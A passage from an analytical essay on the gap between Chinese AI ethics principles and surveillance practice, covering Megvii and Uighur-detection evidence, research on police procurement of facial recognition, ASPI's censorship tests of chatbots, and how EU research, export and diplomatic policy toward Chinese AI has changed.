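Human Rights Watch had reverse-engineered the app and found Face++ code in its log-in function. Megvii then told the group that the account named in the code had never been active. Human Rights Watch checked, agreed that the code was "inoperable", and wrote that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in developing the app, the South China Morning Post reported. The group also removed Megvii's name from its recommendations, but said they still applied to any firm providing public security technology in Xinjiang, according to Biometric Update. Megvii told The Edge Singapore that it had no relationship with the platform's database, had granted no licences for the app and did not know why its technology appeared there.

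The correction clears Megvii of one serious charge but does not affect the evidence about the police laboratory or the later evidence about detecting Uighurs.

Megvii's other defence, that it cannot prevent misuse by third parties, is reasonable for a general tool that matches one face to another. It is much weaker for software designed to recognise an ethnic group, because the harmful use is the product's purpose. Megvii also made this argument in the same month that it issued customers a protocol for using its products correctly, which would be of little use if the company could not influence what they did.

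The timing of Megvii's ethics programme suggests that it was at least partly a response to outside pressure. In June 2019 the Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions on Megvii and four other Chinese firms, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*. Megvii published its principles the following month and applied to list its shares in Hong Kong the same year. The programme may still have been sincere, since companies can learn from criticism.

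Megvii's ethics committee included outside experts as well as executives, and it was supposed to make recommendations to the board based on internal investigations and whistleblower reports. But one of the international members Megvii listed said he had never joined. If he was right, the company was advertising outside oversight that it partly lacked. Arcesati's timeline stops in January 2021, only eighteen months after Megvii set up the committee, so she was judging its effect early.

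### What patents, tenders and code can prove

Most of what outsiders know about these firms comes from documents that companies and police forces produced for other purposes. IPVM's January 2021 report, for example, relied on patents. A patent filing shows that a company worked on an idea and thought it worth protecting, but not that it sold a product. Arcesati reports that several video surveillance projects across China required the ability to detect Uighurs. These tender requirements are strong evidence of what the police wanted to buy, but they cannot show whether the systems worked once installed. The Human Rights Watch correction shows that code is limited evidence too, since the code was in the app but nobody had used it.

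These sources are more convincing together. Police asked for Uighur detection and several companies developed it, so at least one of them probably sold it.

Megvii's case alone does not show how common its behaviour was. The company is a good illustration because it had an unusually developed ethics programme and had been investigated unusually closely, but both also make it untypical. The US government added Megvii to the Entity List during a trade dispute with China, so the listing is not independent confirmation either.

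### Testing the incentives with contract data

Two years after the MERICS report, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) published a much larger body of evidence in *AI-tocracy*. They studied almost every Chinese company that makes facial recognition AI, 7,837 in all. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that public security bodies had awarded to these firms. One was for a police system in Heilongjiang province that had to cover at least 30 million people. They also used news reports to record 9,267 protests, demands and threats, and added data from the official register of new software.

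The economists first asked whether unrest leads police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, so they repeated the test using only the unrest predicted by local weather and whether there were protests elsewhere that day. The effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

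The purchases also seem to have helped police curb protest, so police are likely to buy again. Weather that makes protest more likely had about a quarter less effect where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

The effect on the companies matters most for Arcesati's argument. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first government contract came from a public security body in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, although the data set contains only 176 export deals.

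One likely reason is that police contracts can give a company access to huge numbers of images of faces, which it can use to improve products for shops and banks as well. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) makes the related argument that an authoritarian government can subsidize its technology firms with surveillance data. It weighs this advantage against the harm that censorship and surveillance do to creativity.

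It is less certain that police contracts help firms more than other government contracts do. In the basic comparison, firms with a police contract in a place with recent unrest developed nearly ten more products over two years than firms with a contract from another public body in a similar place. When the economists adjusted for the firm's size and the contract's value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant when they used unrest predicted from the weather. They argue that adjusting for size and value may go too far, because the money is one way a contract helps a firm.

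The study strongly supports the financial part of Arcesati's explanation. A firm that refuses police work gives up the contract and may also fall behind in the commercial market. The results hold when Xinjiang is excluded, so the incentive also exists outside the region with the harshest surveillance.

But Beraja and colleagues did not examine ethics codes, so they cannot say whether firms that had one behaved differently. They also inferred the political motive for a contract from its timing. Only 1,095 of the firms, or 14 percent, had any public security contract, so a firm can evidently make facial recognition in China without selling directly to the police. The data do not show whether the other firms refused, lost the bidding or never tried. The economists warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its progress in AI mainly to repression.

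### The same firms in the age of chatbots

Ryan and colleagues brought the evidence up to 2025, using procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and their own tests of AI models. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study, and ASPI mainly aims to give the Australian government ideas on security policy. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, and readers can check many of the documents, but the study is more prosecutorial in tone than Arcesati's report.

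Baidu, one of the companies in the MERICS report, supplied an AI platform for Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district. The 2023 procurement document covers illegal parking and street vendors. It also requires the system to monitor gathering crowds and raise an alarm, but doesn't specify what kind of crowd would justify one.

iFlytek developed a system that advises Shanghai's police, prosecutors and judges on criminal cases, including whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, among them a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, algorithms or accuracy. The Governance Principles ask for AI that gradually becomes open to audit, and a defence lawyer in Shanghai would have seen little sign of it.

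Ryan and colleagues describe the party-state as "both the regulator and a client" in online censorship. Chinese law requires platforms to censor their users, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller companies the AI tools to do it. This adds to Arcesati's account by showing that the state can create a market for political control without buying anything itself.

The study also describes a case where the market failed. Commercial language models handle Uighur and Tibetan badly because these languages have too few speakers to justify the investment. The state has therefore funded a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which develops models to analyse public opinion in Uighur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. This fits an explanation based on incentives rather well, since companies supplied surveillance where it was profitable and the government turned to a university for work that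 was not.

The firmest results come from ASPI's own experiment on censorship. ASPI showed six AI models about 200 images, most of them politically sensitive, and asked for descriptions in English and in two forms of written Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the sensitive requests when Alibaba's international cloud service hosted it. When an American provider hosted the same model, it answered 98 percent in English, but only 80 percent in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. So some of the censorship came from the hosting service, and some was probably in the model itself.

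The findings on policing and courts are weaker. "Lofty principles, conflicting incentives" acknowledges that officials and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, but it does not check their claims in detail. The report's evidence shows fairly clearly what the authorities want from AI, but is less reliable on what they already have.

### Official replies and other countries

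The Chinese government presents surveillance as protection. It calls its policy in Xinjiang a campaign against violent terrorism, and in 2017 a magazine of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, told readers that "20 million cameras are protecting you". The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would only assist judges and never make rulings. These statements defend the purpose of the systems but do not address the charge that police and companies built software to single out an ethnic group.

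A better objection is that other countries also use and export AI for surveillance, and Arcesati concedes that China is "certainly not alone" in this. The export records that Beraja and colleagues used include an Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police and a sale to China by the German company Bosch, which supplied security systems for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. Ryan and colleagues add that Western technology companies helped China's surveillance system enormously in its early years, and that an American program for predicting reoffending showed serious racial disparities.

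Arcesati thinks China differs in the scale of its ambition to strengthen authoritarian rule with AI. Ryan and colleagues think it differs in intent, because harm results mostly from neglect in democracies and from design in China. That distinction is too simple, since a company that sells surveillance tools to a foreign police force also makes a deliberate choice. It may be more useful to compare how likely such a system is to be stopped after it has caused harm. China's data protection law leaves the police wide exceptions, the 2026 Ethics Review Measures mainly cover development, and the Party controls the courts. The Hangzhou wildlife park lost in court, but Arcesati reports no case in which a police force did.

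## What the report asked of Europe and what followed

Despite her findings, Arcesati ended the MERICS report by calling engagement with Chinese actors critical for the EU. She reasoned that Europe would have to deal with the results of China's work on AI whether or not it engaged. China was advancing quickly in AI and its companies were expanding abroad. Beijing had hosted the first meeting of an influential AI standards committee, and Chinese firms were working on ethics projects in the leading international standards bodies.

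She also saw some common ground. She took the resemblance between the Governance Principles and EU guidelines as a sign that Chinese researchers were already drawing on European work. Europe and China also had an interest in compatible safety rules for self-driving cars, since the cars must stop for pedestrians in both places and brake testing has little to do with politics.

European and Chinese officials could sign the same statement without agreeing on much, because terms such as "human rights" and "harmony" can mean different things to each side. Arcesati also considers the phrase "community of common destiny", which appears in the Beijing AI Principles, part of a political project to keep the Chinese regime stable and promote its interests abroad.

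Her advice to European governments had five parts. Europe has since moved toward much of it, but there is no sign that her report caused this.

### Caution towards official outreach

Arcesati wanted policymakers to treat Chinese diplomacy on AI ethics with great caution, but not to refuse contact. The EU has roughly followed that course. In September 2023 the two sides held their first high-level digital dialogue in three years, according to Reuters' *China and EU hold talks on AI, cross-border data flow*. ANSA (2023) reported that Vera Jourova, a vice-president of the European Commission, spoke there of engaging China in "designing effective governance at the multilateral level", despite very different approaches.

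Lower-level contacts are friendlier. In September 2026, members of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, met Chinese counterparts in Hangzhou, and both sides called for closer cooperation on governing AI. A Portuguese member, Vasco De Mello, argued that no country could manage the risks alone because data crosses borders. This account comes from *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, so it may make the meeting sound more harmonious than it was.

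European governments have been more careful about joining institutions. No Western state had joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization by the end of August 2026, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). The EU did speak that July at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, which its representative called the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

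### Standards with like-minded democracies

Arcesati also wanted Europe to work with other democracies on standards based on liberal-democratic values. The EU AI Act, still a proposal when she wrote, puts some of those values into law. It restricts social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and facial recognition in public spaces. In ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), Tom Abram, a researcher at the Foundation for Strategic Research in France, writes that China uses both more widely.

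The size of the European market gives the Act some influence over foreign companies, but a firm could follow the rules in Europe and still supply the police in Xinjiang. Abram warns against assuming that other countries will copy European law. He recalls that before the Act was finished, some people in Brussels already expected it to set global standards. The Commission has since adjusted the timetable for applying it, partly because of worries about competitiveness.

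Europe has preferred to cooperate with countries such as Japan and Canada. Japan's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, covers global challenges and industrial competitiveness from 2026, according to UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy*. The same summary lists Egypt as associated with the whole programme, so shared democratic values are evidently not a condition. The United States has also become a difficult partner. Abram describes the US government's repeated attacks on the EU's data rules.

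China's position in technical standards has remained strong. In China Economic Net's *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026), the chair of the security standards group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, called China the group's largest partner. He was speaking to Chinese state media at a conference in China, so some praise was to be expected. Still, his remark suggests that European governments cannot set these standards with friendly countries alone.

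### Research with Chinese partners

The MERICS report recommended robust ethical guidelines for joint AI research but did not measure how much joint research there was. Two years later, Arcesati, Chang and colleagues measured it in *AI Entanglements* (2023). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, for English-language work on AI published between 2017 and 2022. They counted papers with at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and one at an institution in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

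British institutions took part in about 47 percent of the 36,951 papers found, and German ones in about 12 percent. Joint papers grew from around 5 percent of Europe's AI output in 2017 to around 10 percent in 2021. Roughly half of the papers disclosed their funding, and 80 percent of those received Chinese funding.

The most worrying figure is the 16,386 papers, 44 percent of the total, that had a co-author at a Chinese institution the military controls or has close ties to. This number is probably best treated as rough, because the partners in the study's own breakdown account for only about 14,000 papers, even if a paper with two such partners counts twice. Readers also can't tell much about the research from an author's employer, and many papers with these universities were about medicine or the environment.

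Some of the work was much closer to the surveillance that concerned Arcesati in 2021. A University of Huddersfield researcher co-wrote a paper on detecting "abnormalities" in people's behaviour on video. The Chinese co-authors came from a university that runs joint laboratories with the Ministry of Public Security. In another case, iFlytek, the speech recognition company that worked for police, approached a European researcher, who took security advice and did not go ahead.

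Ethical guidelines for AI research are hard to write because the same technique can serve different purposes. "Lofty principles, conflicting incentives" gives the example of computer vision, which can help doctors find cancerous cells and help police pick out the facial features of an ethnic group. A rule against the technique would stop both uses, so the report recommends considering the partner, the specific research and its likely use together.

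By then, the Commission had recommended caution with partners tied to the military, the defence industry or a government research body in a country under an arms embargo. The British and Dutch governments had set up advisory services, and Denmark had begun a wider effort after journalists investigated research links with Chinese partners, including the camera maker Hikvision. But the Commission's wording was mainly about the military, so it did not clearly cover a private company that sold software to the police.

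### The Horizon Europe restrictions

The EU later went beyond advice and closed much of Horizon Europe, its €93.5 billion funding programme, to China. Until the latest changes, the EU had been cautious only about projects close to market, according to Table.Media's *Horizon Europe* (2026). Science|Business reported on a draft that would exclude Chinese organisations from about half of the programme, including the areas of health, civil security, and digital technology, industry and space.

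The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026).

| Type of project or partner | Can Chinese organisations take part? |
|---|---|
| Innovation projects, which are closest to market | No |
| Most other research and innovation projects | No, unless the call for proposals allows it |
| Research in listed areas, such as democracy and governance, cultural heritage, climate science, biodiversity and food | Yes |
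| Any project, if the partner is a university under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | No |

An organisation that the rules exclude from a project cannot join even as a subcontractor or an unpaid partner, though the Commission may grant exceptions case by case. UKRO says the new restrictions also apply to organisations based in Europe but controlled from China.

The ban on the industry ministry's universities covers the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which are nominally civilian but supply the Chinese military with research and staff. Arcesati and colleagues attribute about 10,000 joint papers to these seven universities, again counting some twice. Most of that research probably never depended on Horizon money, since so much of the disclosed funding was Chinese. European professors can still write papers with colleagues at these universities using other funding.

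The reasons for the restrictions differ from those Arcesati gave in 2021. The European Commission cites the unwanted transfer of intellectual property, China's strategy of combining civilian and military technology, and a lack of progress in talks on fair conditions for innovation. It does not mention surveillance or human rights. Under the list of open areas, a Chinese philosopher could in principle join a project on AI and democracy, but a Chinese engineer working on removing bias from algorithms would usually be shut out.

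### Export controls

Arcesati hoped that the EU's recently reformed export controls would prevent European hardware, software and research from enabling unethical uses of AI, in China or elsewhere. Her 2023 study shows how difficult that is. EU controls on AI-related technology mostly cover hardware, which governments can stop at the border. Basic research is exempt, and governments can do little to control an algorithm once it is published.

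The controls have some effect on software. A university compliance officer told Arcesati and colleagues that a national authority had stopped a project with a Chinese defence university over AI software that was not on any control list but could have had a military use. The officer also said that scientists at the officer's own university routinely did "clearly dual-use" work, meaning work with civilian and military applications, with partners linked to China's military and security services. Most of this work was not basic research, so the exemption does not explain why it continued.

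The study suggested that governments consider controls on trained models and on AI software built for particular uses. Such controls would suit some surveillance products better than hardware controls. Software for recognising an ethnic group, unlike an ordinary camera or a general vision model, has a narrow purpose that an official could describe in a control list. But the study noted that new controls would require political will.

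### Holding Beijing to the G20 principles

China did not join the OECD's AI principles, which Arcesati found unsurprising given their emphasis on democratic values and human rights. But as a G20 member, it signed that group's principles, which were based on the OECD's. She wanted the EU to keep pressing Beijing to respect the G20 principles. They are not binding, so European officials can only try to persuade or embarrass Beijing into following them.

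Jourova tried something similar at the 2023 talks, where she called for a "clear commitment to defend universal human rights" and raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, according to ANSA. Such pressure is unlikely to persuade officials who see no conflict between their principles and surveillance. It may still be worth applying, because silence would help Beijing present its signature as proof of good conduct.

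### From ethics to economic security

In *EU*, a chapter for a network of European think tanks, Arcesati (2026) describes a shift in Europe from largely unconditional openness in science and technology towards "de-risking" and economic security. De-risking means reducing dependence on China without cutting ties altogether. The EU adopted an Economic Security Strategy in 2023, and in December 2025 it published what she calls its clearest official diagnosis so far of the challenge from China.

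Her examples are chips, car batteries and solar equipment. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner. China then blocked shipments of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers had to cut or suspend production. Even a government that had paid little attention to facial recognition in Xinjiang could hardly ignore that. More than 80 percent of Europe's solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, come from China, and suppliers need remote access to update them.

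Ethics and human rights were central to her conclusions in 2021 but barely feature in this chapter, partly because the network was writing about China as a technology power. However, the same change appears in an official document, the Horizon rules. The 2023 study is somewhere in between, discussing ethical, human rights and military risks together.

With this change, European officials reviewing economic security could overlook a Chinese company that sells ethnic profiling software only to Chinese police, because it creates no dependence in Europe. They might treat a maker of ordinary chips as a high priority even if it has no connection to surveillance.

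Economic arguments have not produced decisive action either. Arcesati points to high costs, companies' continued interest in China's market, and divisions between member states. Pressure from the Trump administration has made de-risking more expensive, though she does not expect it to change Europe's basic assessment of China.

### China builds its own institutions

In 2021 Arcesati described China's role in intergovernmental work on AI as limited, but that has changed. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more soon joined. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a decision it published that day.

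SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37 members. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the three it counts as European are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. WAICO will train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers and support the UN's work. Its founding agreement stresses national sovereignty. DENIC notes that the agreement gives no role to non-state representatives, although companies and academics helped to write China's own principles.

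The organisation's influence is uncertain. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. She considers the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts, which had little success, but wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced. Countries that cannot afford the best American models may care more about cheap technology and training than about whose ethical principles accompany them.

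China also released an action plan on international AI ethics governance on 17 July. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan calls for ethical oversight throughout an AI system's life, controls that vary with risk, and open sharing of tools that protect privacy and reduce bias. It asks countries to act "in light of their national conditions", which leaves each government plenty of room to decide what ethics requires.

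The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided the plan and will help carry it out. It also led the 2026 Ethics Review Measures and supervises the defence universities that Europe has barred from Horizon. European officials who want to discuss AI ethics with China may therefore end up dealing with a ministry they regard as a security risk.

### What Xi meant by control

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the same day. He called for AI to remain "always under human control" and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He also objected to stretching national security too far in AI. The objection could apply to Europe's new restrictions as well as American ones, though he named no country.

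In the DigiChina forum, Arcesati noted Xi's reference to "loss of control", his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She thought he probably meant AI systems going wrong, but "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She did not think the speech clearly showed that China's leaders shared international researchers' worries about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

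Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was somewhat more hopeful in the same forum. She saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift, because Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly, near the end of their speeches. Chinese models are now close to the frontier, which gives Beijing more reason to take the risks seriously. Arcesati suggested watching whether technical safety research speeds up or the state merely increases its control over the industry, and that seems a better test than leaders' speeches.

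### How closely to cooperate

Abram argues for closer cooperation because the EU and China are both leading regulators of AI, and because cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation cross borders. He thinks Chinese participants are truly engaged in ethical discussions and share more with Europeans than people assume. He also thinks Europe could learn from China's early rules on labelling synthetic media and from its algorithm registers.

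The registers focus on public opinion, which makes them a less comfortable model for Europe. Abram accepts that Europe could not copy them directly. He says European law mainly protects citizens from abuses by the state, while Chinese law empowers the state to protect the social and political order from everyone else.

Dependence on Chinese models is another reason for caution. Chinese models that anyone can download are among the most popular in the world, as Marielle Düh writes in Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race*. She argues that China aims to spread its AI as widely as possible rather than to reach superintelligence first. If she is right, European governments could find it harder to criticise Chinese practice as more of their companies rely on these models.

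Abram and Arcesati disagree less than this suggests. He wants "targeted and pragmatic cooperation" without naivety, and she opposed cutting ties in both 2021 and 2023. They differ mainly in how much they trust shared language. Cooperation could sensibly start with labelling synthetic media, because either side can check whether a video carries a label. An agreement on human control would be much harder to check. European negotiators might take "human control" to mean that an operator can switch a system off, while their Chinese counterparts might think it also means that the Party decides what the system may tell people.
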